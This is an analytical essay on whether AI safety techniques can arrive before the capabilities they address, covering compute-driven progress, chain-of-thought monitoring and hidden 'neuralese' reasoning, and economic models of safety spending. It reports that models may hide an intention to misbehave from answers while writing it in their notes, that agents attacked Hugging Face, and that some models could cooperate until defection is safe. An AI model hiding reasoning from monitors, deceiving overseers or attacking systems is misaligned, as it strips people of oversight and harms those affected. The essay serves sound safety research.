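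Compute has much more influence on how much an idea helps. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with the older LSTM, a design that reads text one word at a time. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a low level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute developers used in 2023, they estimated that switching to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, an 8-fold gain saves a little over two years of waiting, and a 352-fold gain saves more than six.

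Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to transformers and a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, and both changes become more valuable as compute grows. An older rule, from 2020, was based on small models, where the two rules give similar results, so its error was hard to notice.

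These results come from models with at most 29 million parameters, and the extrapolated figures are sensitive to small errors in how fast LSTMs improve with scale. The direction of the finding therefore matters more than the exact figure of 352. The finding also undercuts the common assumption that efficiency gains are interchangeable with more training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists that assumption among the weaknesses in the data on AI research.

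Multi-query attention is an example of how this affects order. A Google researcher proposed it in 2019 and tested it on small models, where saving memory hardly mattered. Developers adopted it slowly, and it became standard in several large models only when memory was a bottleneck. If he had proposed it two years later, the effect on AI would have been much the same. Compute therefore sets the earliest date at which ideas of this kind are useful, but it doesn't ensure that anyone finds them by then. A compute-dependent idea that comes early has little effect, good or bad, until there is enough compute to make it useful, but the loss from finding one late increases each year as compute grows.

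### Simultaneous invention

One argument that the order is largely fixed is that people often make the same discovery independently. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made separately, and asked whether inventions are inevitable. The sociologist Robert Merton later called multiple discovery "the dominant pattern rather than a subsidiary one" and thought that the discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

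Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply this to AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they believe humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it chooses. They argue that each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depends on ground lenses, and that people soon find whatever has become possible. Two men on different continents discovered the modern way of smelting aluminum in 1886, and lawyers for two inventors of the telephone filed papers on the same day. When the Spanish reached Mexico, they and the Aztecs had both developed irrigation, currency, the use of zero and cities laid out on grids, after more than 10,000 years apart.

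Barnett and colleagues argue that countries were able to hold back nuclear power because coal and gas were good substitutes, and human cloning because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think AI would quickly give a decisive advantage to whoever adopts it, so opposition can delay it but not prevent it.

This is a strong argument about which technologies people will eventually have, but a weaker one about their order. Dependence fixes the order of only some discoveries. Rotary embedding and FlashAttention both build on the transformer, but neither needs the other, so researchers could have found them in either order. Lists of simultaneous discoveries also leave out ideas that went undiscovered for years after they became possible.

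The essay's example from AI leaves room for changes of order. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's sales that the compute for a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They count this as a short delay, but two years is the whole gap between the training method and the test in the example of the two ideas. At 2.5-fold growth a year, compute also multiplies about sixfold in that time. They treat American controls on strong encryption as a failure because the controls collapsed within five years, but a five-year delay might still be useful to someone who only wanted a particular protection to exist first.

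Critics have mostly attacked the essay's fatalism. Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that differential technological development is achievable. Kulveit objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that the argument ignores how coordination could change, since a civilization that acted deliberately could choose its path even though humanity is not very coordinated now. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, regard the prominent debates about AI's future as philosophical disagreements about technological change more than disputes over facts. But part of this debate is factual, because researchers can measure how long people take to find an idea once it becomes possible. For AI, that delay seems to range from a few weeks to several years.

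### Other paths AI could have taken

In the 2023 debate with Christiano, Conjecture argued that science does not always take the most efficient path, and that large general language models were only one of several approaches researchers could have ended up with. They might instead have built systems out of explicit symbols and rules, or divided problems among many smaller LSTMs. Conjecture thought the present approach was among the worse ones for safety, though a single system that learned purely by trial and error, without human language, would have been worse.

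The work of Gundlach and colleagues counts against the LSTM alternative. If LSTMs need hundreds of times as much compute as transformers at modern scale, any company that tried transformers would have pulled ahead of those that did not. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent years tuning transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs and think better settings could narrow the gap. Still, extra tuning would have to make up a very large difference. Compute probably did not determine when the field would turn to large language models, but it made them hard to abandon once someone had tried them at scale.

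Step-by-step prompting, Conjecture's other example, also depended on scale. In January 2022, Google researchers published the paper that made chain-of-thought prompting widely known. They reported that it helped only models with around 100 billion parameters. GPT-3, released in mid-2020, was that large, which would explain why people found the trick so soon after its release and not before.

Compute fixed the date of the discovery to within a few months, but the timing of its use could still vary by years. The trick stayed mostly within the small circle that Conjecture described for about a year and a half, until the Google paper. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length in this way, in September 2024, more than four years after GPT-3. Limited access to GPT-3 made some delay likely, but the length of the delay also depended on what people published and which lines of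 research companies thought worth funding.

### Readable reasoning came before hidden reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting led to models that reason in text people can read. Developers could instead have first built models that reason in hidden internal states, and which capability comes first matters a great deal for oversight.

A language model does a limited amount of calculation before it produces each word. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that even the best models cannot solve a complex problem in one such step. They write down an intermediate result and read it back in for the next step, much as a person uses scratch paper, and these notes are called the chain of thought. A model with hidden reasoning would instead carry its intermediate results forward as long lists of numbers, which researchers call neuralese.

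Written notes are easier to oversee because the model learned what the words mean from human text. An automated monitor can read them and block a suspicious action or send it to a person for review. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), the notes can reveal more than the answers because training often rewards a model only for its final answer. The model may learn to keep an intention to misbehave out of its answer but still write it in its notes. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the notes can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the notes were one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened, according to a policy expert interviewed in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses* (Kahn,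 2026). The notes are incomplete, though, because a model also calculates between words.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes measuring a model's opaque serial depth, which is the longest chain of calculations, each needing the result of the one before, that the model can complete without passing through something readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter rules for what counts as readable and finds that the depth of publicly available models has grown slowly in recent years, mostly in line with the number of layers. Designs that pass hidden states from one word to the next could increase this depth enormously, because the chain could then run through everything the model writes.

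Opaque depth depends heavily on whether people judge a model's intermediate steps to be readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole passage and revises it in up to 48 steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model's opaque depth is roughly 48 times that of an ordinary model if people cannot interpret the intermediate drafts, but only 1.1 times if they can.

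Readable reasoning came first even though researchers had already thought of an alternative. In 2018, two years before GPT-3, Google researchers proposed a transformer that runs the same layers repeatedly, refining a hidden state each time. Readable reasoning needed no new training, since anyone could get a large language model to write out its steps just by asking. The first method that worked at scale happened to be one that people could read, and nobody planned it as a safety measure.

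Compute requirements do not clearly favor hidden reasoning. Developers have shown most interest in the looped transformer, also called recurrent depth, which repeats a block of layers several times before each word. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 small models to measure how much the repetition helps. Running a block four times took as much compute as running four different blocks, but helped only about as much as running 1.9 different blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. A better way of connecting the loops raised the benefit from 1.9 blocks to about 2.5.

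On this evidence, a developer whose main constraint is training compute should avoid looping. But Schwethelm and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and they cite other work in which looped models did worse at that but matched or beat ordinary models on reasoning tests. A looped model also needs less memory, because it stores fewer parameters for the same amount of calculation. *Parcae* (2026) kept the number of parameters fixed and found that the best use of a larger training budget was to add loops and data together. Serving users also takes compute. A model has to run in full for every word of its notes, so one that thinks more between words and writes fewer notes may need less compute per answer, even if each word takes more. Kahn says this kind of saving makes recurrent depth attractive to companies whose customers complain about prices.

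In early September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model, and OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. If they are right, Astra still has to write down much of its thinking. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several of the experts Kahn describes worried less about Astra itself than that competitors might copy the technique and take it further.

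Developers decide how many loops to use, and they can know the consequences in advance. Sheffield and colleagues point out that anyone with the design and training plan can work out a model's opaque depth before training starts, and they want companies to publish the figure.

Scale is also making models harder to monitor, whatever design a company picks. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracked how well models solve problems without writing notes and how well they can control what their notes contain. Models that were better at predicting text after initial training could do more without notes. Some design changes had the same effect, while training on rewards and on text from other models could increase control over the notes. The researchers expect monitoring to get harder as models become more capable. *Astra is hard to monitor*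 quotes Pachocki saying that OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and reports that it works substantially less well on Astra than on its predecessor, Sol.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond reading the chain of thought. A company that refuses to add loops can keep its models' reasoning readable for longer. To keep it readable indefinitely, the company would probably also have to stop improving its models' text prediction, which is much of what developers buy compute for.

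## Does it reduce risk if safety techniques arrive before the capabilities they address?

Developers can change the order of some discoveries, because a useful idea may turn up months or years after it becomes possible. Finding a safety technique early reduces risk only if AI would have been dangerous in the interval before someone found the technique anyway. How dangerous that interval is depends on where the danger comes from.

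### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk accumulates with time spent in a situation. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody deflects asteroids. Step risk comes from moving to a new situation and generally does not depend on how long the move takes.

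A model in use creates state risk because it has new chances every month to act against its developers' intentions or to help someone do harm. Training a stronger model is itself a step risk, because nobody yet knows how it will behave.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the AI now in use has a 1% chance each month of causing a catastrophe. Researchers call this monthly rate a hazard. Hazards add up, so the total after a year is 0.12, which makes the probability of catastrophe 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. Training the next model adds another 0.12, whether the company does it next year or the year after. Suppose also that a safety technique would halve both hazards from the day someone finds it.

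| When the company trains the next model | When the technique arrives | State hazard | Step hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | Never, or just after training | 0.12 | 0.12 | 21% |
| Month 24 | Never, or just after training | 0.24 | 0.12 | 30% |
| Month 12 | Just before training | 0.12 | 0.06 | 16% |
| Month 12 | At the start | 0.06 | 0.06 | 11% |
| Month 24 | Month 12 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 21% |

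Waiting an extra year without learning anything leaves the step just as dangerous and adds a year of state risk. Having the technique first lowers the step hazard without any delay. If the company waits a year so that researchers can find the technique, total risk stays the same in this example, because the extra year of exposure adds as much danger as the technique removes.

A longer wait also prolongs exposure to dangers unrelated to AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that superintelligence could reduce most other risks to humanity, such as those from synthetic biology, so delaying it lowers the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with the rest. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought it was. But people who disagree with him can still agree on finding safety techniques first, which doesn't require delaying AI.

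### A model of compute, capability and safety

Real AI systems are dangerous in both ways at once, and safety research uses compute that a company could use for something else. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models these trade-offs for a single leading company in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Gan follows the company through a "takeoff", which starts when AI can automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts at virtually every mental task.

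The company's compute doubles every six months whatever the company does. The company divides all of it among capability research (share *x*, 50% in the baseline), safety research (*s*, 5%) and serving customers (*i*, 45%).

Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. Its pace depends on how much compute goes into capability research and on how much the company's own AI helps with that research:

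pace of capability = φ(*F*) × √(*x* × *K*)

Here *K* is the company's total compute and φ(*F*) is the productivity of research done with a model of capability *F*. Because of the square root, the company must quadruple its research compute to double its pace. Over the takeoff, compute rises eightfold and productivity rises tenfold as AI takes on more of the work, so progress is about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start.

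At the baseline shares, the takeoff lasts 18 months. AI takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and three to cover the second. If the company halved its research share, the takeoff would last 22.1 months, about four months longer. The delay would be 7.5 months if compute stayed constant, but the company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

The model has a fixed chip schedule, as in the argument that order makes no difference, but compute alone does not set the pace of progress, because better AI also speeds up research. The model treats ideas as a product of capability research rather than a separate input, and the rate at which they arrive depends on compute and AI, not on luck.

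Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*:

knowledge gained per month = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%))

Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because the company learns by studying the models it has released. The other half comes from safety compute, which has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and putting all compute into safety makes it only 2.7 times as fast.

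Knowledge reduces the hazard of the current model and of every later one:

hazard per month = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace] × e^(−*S*)

The first term in the brackets is state risk, which the company incurs each month it has a model of capability *F*. The second is step risk, which it incurs for each unit of capability it gains. Since *S* scales down both, adding about 0.69 to *S* halves all later danger. A year of safety research at the usual share cuts later danger to 36% of what it would have been.

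Gan took the main risk figures from an example by the AI Futures Project, which put the chance of losing control of AI during an 18-month takeoff at 75%. The project thought the chance would fall to 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treated this policy as a 12-month pause at the start and calculated how productive safety research must be for the pause to reduce the risk to 40%. Gan considers 75% the top of a plausible range and also ran the model at 25%.

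Gan assumed the rest, including an even split between state and step risk. Three quarters of the danger falls in the upper half of the capability range, and so in the last three months. The compute figures are close to Anthropic's. The company estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, and its spending on compute doubled about every six months in the year to mid-2026. Gan calls doubling every six months a fast case, and it is much faster than the 2.5-fold yearly growth in chip sales.

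### One technique at different dates

We can use Gan's equations to calculate how much a single technique reduces risk depending on when it arrives. Suppose the technique halves all later danger and the company otherwise proceeds at full speed, so every capability arrives on the same date regardless of when the technique does.

| When the technique arrives | Capability at that point | Chance of catastrophe |
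|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Month 12 | 0.29 | 54% |
| Month 15 | 0.49 | 58% |
| Month 17 | 0.75 | 65% |
| After the takeoff | 1 | 75% |

Order matters in this scenario, since the technique lowers the risk by up to 25 percentage points without changing the date of any capability. If researchers find it a year into the takeoff instead of at the start, the chance of catastrophe rises by only four points, but another six months' delay raises it by 21 more. A technique can therefore come after some of the capabilities it applies to, but it has to come before the most dangerous ones.

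This follows from the assumption that danger is concentrated at the end. If early systems were more dangerous than Gan assumes, finding the technique at the start would be worth more.

### Spending the same budget earlier

A company can choose when to spend compute looking for a safety technique, but it can't decide to find one early. Gan therefore asked how a company should time its extra safety research if the compute comes from customers. Capability research keeps 50% of compute throughout, so every capability arrives on its original date. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months of average service.

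| Plan | Share of compute for safety | Chance of catastrophe, starting from 75% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safety research | 5% throughout | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| Even spending | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| Two stages | 25.8% until capability reaches 0.3, then 5% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% by the halfway point | 51.0% | 13.8% |

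The twelve-stage plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, without delaying any capability. Most of this reduction comes from doing more safety research rather than from its timing. Spending the budget evenly lowers the chance from 75% to 57.7%, or about 17 points, and spending it early lowers it by about seven more. If the starting risk is 25%, the two reductions are about nine points and three.

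Even those seven points are not entirely due to order. At the start, the company has fewer chips and weaker models, so its customers lose little when it moves a given share of compute to safety. The company can therefore do more safety research for the same loss to customers if it does the research early. By the end of the takeoff, the two-stage plan has produced about 5% more safety knowledge than the even plan. If that larger amount had accumulated at a steady rate, the chance of catastrophe would be 54.4%. Of the 5.5-point difference in risk between the two plans, a little over three points come from having more knowledge and a little over two from having it sooner.

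Gan shows that under the baseline assumptions, a company should lower the ratio of its safety compute to its customer compute by at least 10% a month as the takeoff proceeds, as long as it is free to adjust both. One reason is that knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still ahead. The other is that each percentage point of compute becomes more valuable to customers as the company gets more chips and better models.

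Slowing capability research as well adds little at this budget, lowering the chance of catastrophe by at most another 0.9 percentage points and delaying capabilities by at most half a month. It would matter more if customers were willing to give up six times as much. Front-loading alone would then leave a 30% chance of catastrophe, while combining it with slower research would leave between 14.5% and 21%, depending on how much compute customers could use after the takeoff.

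The benefit of more safety research is also limited if companies race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, models three companies competing for commercial leadership. If all of them must put 25% of their compute into safety but may race as fast as they like, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. If they agree on a common pace that serves their joint interest, the takeoff lasts 69 months instead of 18 and the chance falls to 4.1%.

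That large gap depends partly on how Gan models safety research. Each month adds the same amount of knowledge at a given share of compute, and half of the usual learning needs no compute. Four extra years therefore produce a great deal of knowledge almost automatically. A safety field that had run out of good ideas would gain much less from those years.

### What delay adds

Delay without learning can increase risk, as in the made-up example. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7% of compute, which stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research produced no knowledge, the rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer with each dangerous model and the steps would be as dangerous as before.

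A pause can lower risk even if nobody learns anything, because compute keeps growing while the company waits. Afterwards, the company moves through the most dangerous levels faster and spends less time at each. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points in this way. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises that chance, because the company then spends the pause with a more dangerous model.

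This benefit depends on each step being equally dangerous at any speed. People who worry about a compute overhang believe sudden progress is more dangerous because nobody has time to notice problems and respond. If they are right, the added danger from faster progress after a pause could outweigh the benefit.

Delay helps much more when researchers use it to learn. If the company pauses capability research for the first 12 months and moves that compute to safety, then follows its original path a year late, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%.

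Growing compute makes it easier to do safety research first. Gan considers a company that spends a year using all its compute for safety, then repeats the original capability research while putting the rest of its compute into safety. After the first year the company has four times as many chips, so repeating the research takes an eighth of its compute instead of half. This plan leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe, but customers get nothing for 30 months.

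Delay has another drawback if a rival keeps going. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a further companion paper, adds a second country six months behind the first. Some rules that make the leading country safer then raise the risk for the world, because they slow the leader late in the takeoff and the rival can catch up when AI is most dangerous. Front-loading that customers pay for doesn't shrink the lead, because it delays no capability.

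### The safety tax and its peak

Gan treats danger as something that safety research gradually reduces. One can also ask how much safety work a technology needs at each level before it is safe enough. EA Forum's *alignment tax* defines the term, also called a safety tax, as the extra cost of making AI aligned compared with unaligned AI. Christiano distinguished between finding ways to pay the tax, for example through agreements among developers, and reducing it, for example by making existing algorithms easier to align.

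Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) points out that the tax can change as a technology becomes more powerful. Some problems have solutions that take few resources to keep applying. Fire-resistant materials, for example, also work in much larger buildings than their inventors had in mind. Other problems keep growing with the technology. In computer security, for example, each new system gives attackers new ways in. For many problems, finding a solution takes a lot of resources but using it takes few.

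Cotton-Barratt measures the safety tax as total spending on safety divided by total spending on capabilities. It starts low, because a weak technology needs few safety measures. Once the technology is mature and nothing important is left to discover, the only cost is applying known safety measures. In between, developers usually have to pay for safety research as well, so the tax has a peak. There could be several peaks, or none if researchers had finished the safety research early. He thinks the tax for AI will probably be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent.

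Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on capabilities and needs to have spent $1 billion on safety, a safety tax of 10%. Another $2 billion of capabilities research gives it a new kind of system that needs $4 billion of safety work in total. The tax rises to 33%, and the company has to spend $3 billion on safety in the time it spends $2 billion on capabilities. If it had already spent $3 billion on safety, it would need only $1 billion more.

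The peak in the safety tax matters because companies then have the most reason to skip safety work. Cotton-Barratt guesses that the peak's height matters most for whether they can coordinate on doing enough, followed by how suddenly it comes, how long it lasts and how high the tax remains afterwards. After a large jump in capabilities, developers might need to put nearly all additional work into safety for a while. Safety work done beforehand reduces the amount they need to do then.

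Changing the order of discoveries can make the peak more sudden, though, because a training method discovered late makes AI jump ahead when it is already fairly capable. Even if developers have a test for one fault by then, they face all of the stronger system's other problems at once.

Gan's scenario shows why developers may be unable to put off safety work until risk peaks. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks what it would take to keep the hazard below about 5% a month. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state risk alone would be 57 times too high, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. Even with all compute on safety, each halving takes about 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes at least 17 months. A company that waited until the last three months, when most of the danger arrives, could manage only one halving.

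Adding compute hardly shortens the wait, which resembles Soares's argument that alignment takes serial work. But Gan assumed the diminishing returns that produce this result and did not measure them.

### What the results depend on

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan's figure for the productivity of safety research depends on the AI Futures Project's judgment about a regulatory regime and on treating that regime as a pause. Gan tested other possibilities while keeping the dangers of AI itself fixed. In each case, the company puts 14.5% of its compute into safety throughout the takeoff.

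| What differs from the baseline | Chance of catastrophe with 5% for safety | With 14.5% for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| Safety research is half as productive | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Safety research is 1.5 times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% |
| The earliest knowledge loses half its value by the end | 87.4% | 77.1% |
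| The same share teaches more as compute grows | 59.2% | 35.2% |
| Some danger continues after the takeoff | 95.6% | 84.7% |
| Safety work also speeds up capabilities | 75.0% | 58.7% |

If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, extra safety compute achieves almost nothing before the end of the takeoff. The results also depend on the baseline's assumption that all danger ends once AI surpasses human experts, perhaps because an AI still under control could help align its successors. The table's case for continuing danger instead assumes that a quarter of the final model's state risk remains at first and then declines as knowledge grows. If all of it remained at first, the chance of catastrophe would exceed 99% with or without the extra safety research.

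The advantage of early spending over even spending is more robust. Gan varied the overall level of risk, the split between state and step risk, how late the danger comes and how much a pause helps. Early spending was better every time, by 0.5 to 8.5 points. But all of these tests assumed that safety research is equally productive at every stage, and Christiano and Soares disagree on whether it is.

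Waiting could be better if researchers learn more from stronger models. Gan tested this for a 12-month pause devoted to safety. When safety research became three times as productive over the takeoff, pausing at the very beginning was still best. When early knowledge also lost half its value by the end, the best time to pause moved to month 9. Pausing then lowered the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for pausing at once, so starting too early would be a fairly small mistake.

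A larger rise in productivity could change this conclusion. Gan considers a company choosing how to spread its safety compute over the takeoff, and calculates that the case for front-loading can fail only if safety research becomes more than about 3.2 times as productive by the end, assuming that earlier knowledge keeps its value. Christiano guesses that safety work becomes more than ten times as valuable close to a catastrophe. That guess covers a longer period, but if even half of the rise happened during the takeoff, it would exceed Gan's threshold. Gan's proof would then no longer support front-loading, though front-loading could still be the right choice.

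The case for using compute on safety early also weakens if safety research benefits from having more chips. In Gan's baseline, using 5% of a small stock of compute for safety produces as much knowledge as using 5% of a large one, so the company loses no learning by starting while it has few chips. If learning grows with the square root of compute, this reason for going early disappears. But early knowledge still protects against more of the danger, and customers still lose less while models are weak.

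Safety knowledge may also fail to carry over to new kinds of system. Cotton-Barratt warns that earlier safety investment may become less relevant if AI moves to a different approach, and that some safety work may be impossible until AI reaches a certain level. Reading a model's chain of thought illustrates both problems, because it works only on models that write out their reasoning. Having it early reduces risk only while developers keep building such models. Gan's assumption that half the earliest knowledge fades may therefore be too optimistic for techniques tied to one design, but too pessimistic for general ones such as better testing methods.

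Safety work may also advance capabilities. To estimate the effect, Gan assumed that each unit of safety compute advances capabilities a fifth as much as a unit of capability research. With 14.5% of compute going to safety, the takeoff would end about six days earlier, and the chance of catastrophe would rise only from 58.1% to 58.7%. This much spillover would not cancel the benefit of the extra safety research.

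Because spillover gives customers better models sooner, they lose less overall, and the company could also do more safety research within the same limit. A regulator who knew about the spillover could use that room to lower the chance of catastrophe by a further 5.4 points. In Gan's tests, knowing whether safety work advances capabilities helps a regulator more than knowing whether safety research is weak, because weak research hardly changes which plan is best. But the one-fifth spillover is an assumption, and the real amount probably varies a great deal between kinds of safety work.

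## Can safety work come earlier without bringing capabilities forward too?

Early spending on safety research reduces risk in Gan's model partly because the research yields knowledge no matter when a company pays for it. In practice, some safety techniques do not work until capable models exist, and nobody can test them before then. Others make the model a better product, so developers and investors move faster.

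Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) faced both obstacles. It did little for the weak language models of 2017. Five years later it was used to train ChatGPT, which by one estimate had 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. Christiano, who did much of the early work on RLHF, still defends it, but other people who worry about AI catastrophe think it did more harm than good.

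### How RLHF works

After its initial training, a language model can continue a piece of text. Given a question, it may answer or add three more questions, because documents on the internet do both. Developers want answers that people would approve of, but nobody can write a formula for that, so RLHF lets a computer learn one from people's judgments.

In the version that OpenAI made standard, people first write good answers and the model learns to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The model then gives several answers to the same request, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People see only a small share of the answers, which keeps the cost down.

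Christiano wanted RLHF to be a foundation for better alignment methods. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people, perhaps with AI assistance, to judge a system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences. He expected basic RLHF to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and because a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct. His proposed remedies included amplification, in which people use AI helpers to break a hard question into easier ones, and debate, in which AI systems argue and a person decides which is right. All of these need a model that can learn from scarce and expensive human judgments, which most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought was impractical.

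### Waiting for better models

Christiano wrote his first post on the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. The first experiments, on simulated robots and video games, went surprisingly well. In mid-2017 his colleague Alec Radford helped him try the method on language models. Transformers were not yet available, so they used LSTMs, and the results did not look promising enough to scale up.

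Paul Christiano had planned to finish a version of RLHF for language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. He later judged both schedules about 2.5 times too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI hoping to move on from RLHF to debate, started a larger team in 2018. The team had to build tools for handling large language models while other staff were still building GPT-2, and it finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left, and a follow-up project made the method good enough for products.

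Four years passed between the first post and the first result on language models. Part of the delay was ordinary engineering, but the method also needed models worth correcting, which came from capabilities research.

The remedies, debate and amplification, took longer still. Christiano expected them to start working at about the size of Curie, the second-largest version of GPT-3, and says he was off by about two orders of magnitude. If that means a hundred times as much training compute, compute growing 2.5-fold a year would take about five years to get there, and a little over three at OpenAI's fourfold growth through 2025. He considers this the best argument that his early work made little difference. Since most of the follow-up work did not do well on GPT-3, researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent the time on methods that suit small models.

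Starting early still had some value. Christiano thinks researchers learn which plans are too complicated to work by building things, and that few people will listen to a proposal for fixing RLHF's flaws if nobody has built RLHF and seen them. Some critics worry that RLHF hides faults by teaching models to look good. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them on the judgments of weak supervisors and have stronger supervisors check the results.

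For some safety work, researchers can imitate the conditions they expect later. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny suggest ways to find out whether AI will do good work on questions whose answers nobody can check quickly. One is to keep part of a well-understood field, such as string theory, out of a model's training data and see how much of it the model can work out. Another is to test models on unpublished research, which two institutes that study AI risk hold in some quantity. They also suggest weakening human supervision during training and measuring how much worse the model behaves on harder tasks. A developer could then estimate how a model will behave on tasks too hard for even its best supervisors.

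Researchers can start on such tests with today's models, though Greenblatt and Stastny warn that the results may not carry over to AI that can do the work. They also expect the testing to be a mess if developers have only a few months and much easier if they have a few years, because it depends on human labor and good taste.

Other safety work needs a model that has the dangerous ability. Christiano supports building laboratory examples of the failures he fears most, such as a model that cooperates until it can stop without risk to itself. A commenter on his post objected that the most informative example would get its abilities the same way a future dangerous system would, so building it would advance capabilities.

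### Did RLHF speed up AI?

Christiano guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on RLHF and early language models, sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He reasons that safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so they will usually contribute little to its progress. He also thinks others would have developed RLHF by the time it mattered commercially.

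Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made the guess about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. He wrote that RLHF was "the only substantial difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system in the meantime, except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

Christiano first found Habryka's estimate that ChatGPT accounted for $10 billion of AI investment implausible. He argued that if ChatGPT accounted for that much, then so did the existence of OpenAI, the surprising success of transformers and a dozen other events, and together they would explain far more than the actual variation in AI investment. Habryka then explained his estimate. He put AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion and guessed that it varies by about half from year to year. He attributed half of that variation,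 or $50 billion to $125 billion, to how well products do. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that amount.

Another commenter thought these totals were much too high and guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion. Habryka's guess of $10 billion would then be a fifth of their spending, so either ChatGPT mattered enormously or that guess was also too high.

Christiano had not realized how broadly Habryka was counting. He said he would probably accept an increase of 2% to 5%, which he thought would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the extra money came in a single year. Counting everything, he guessed that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. He thought each dollar of the new money would bring powerful AI forward three to five times as much as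 other AI spending, because more of it would be aimed directly at general AI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a much larger difference by intensifying the race between companies.

The two were therefore only weeks apart. Both figures are guesses about the effect of ChatGPT's release, so RLHF is responsible for only part of it.

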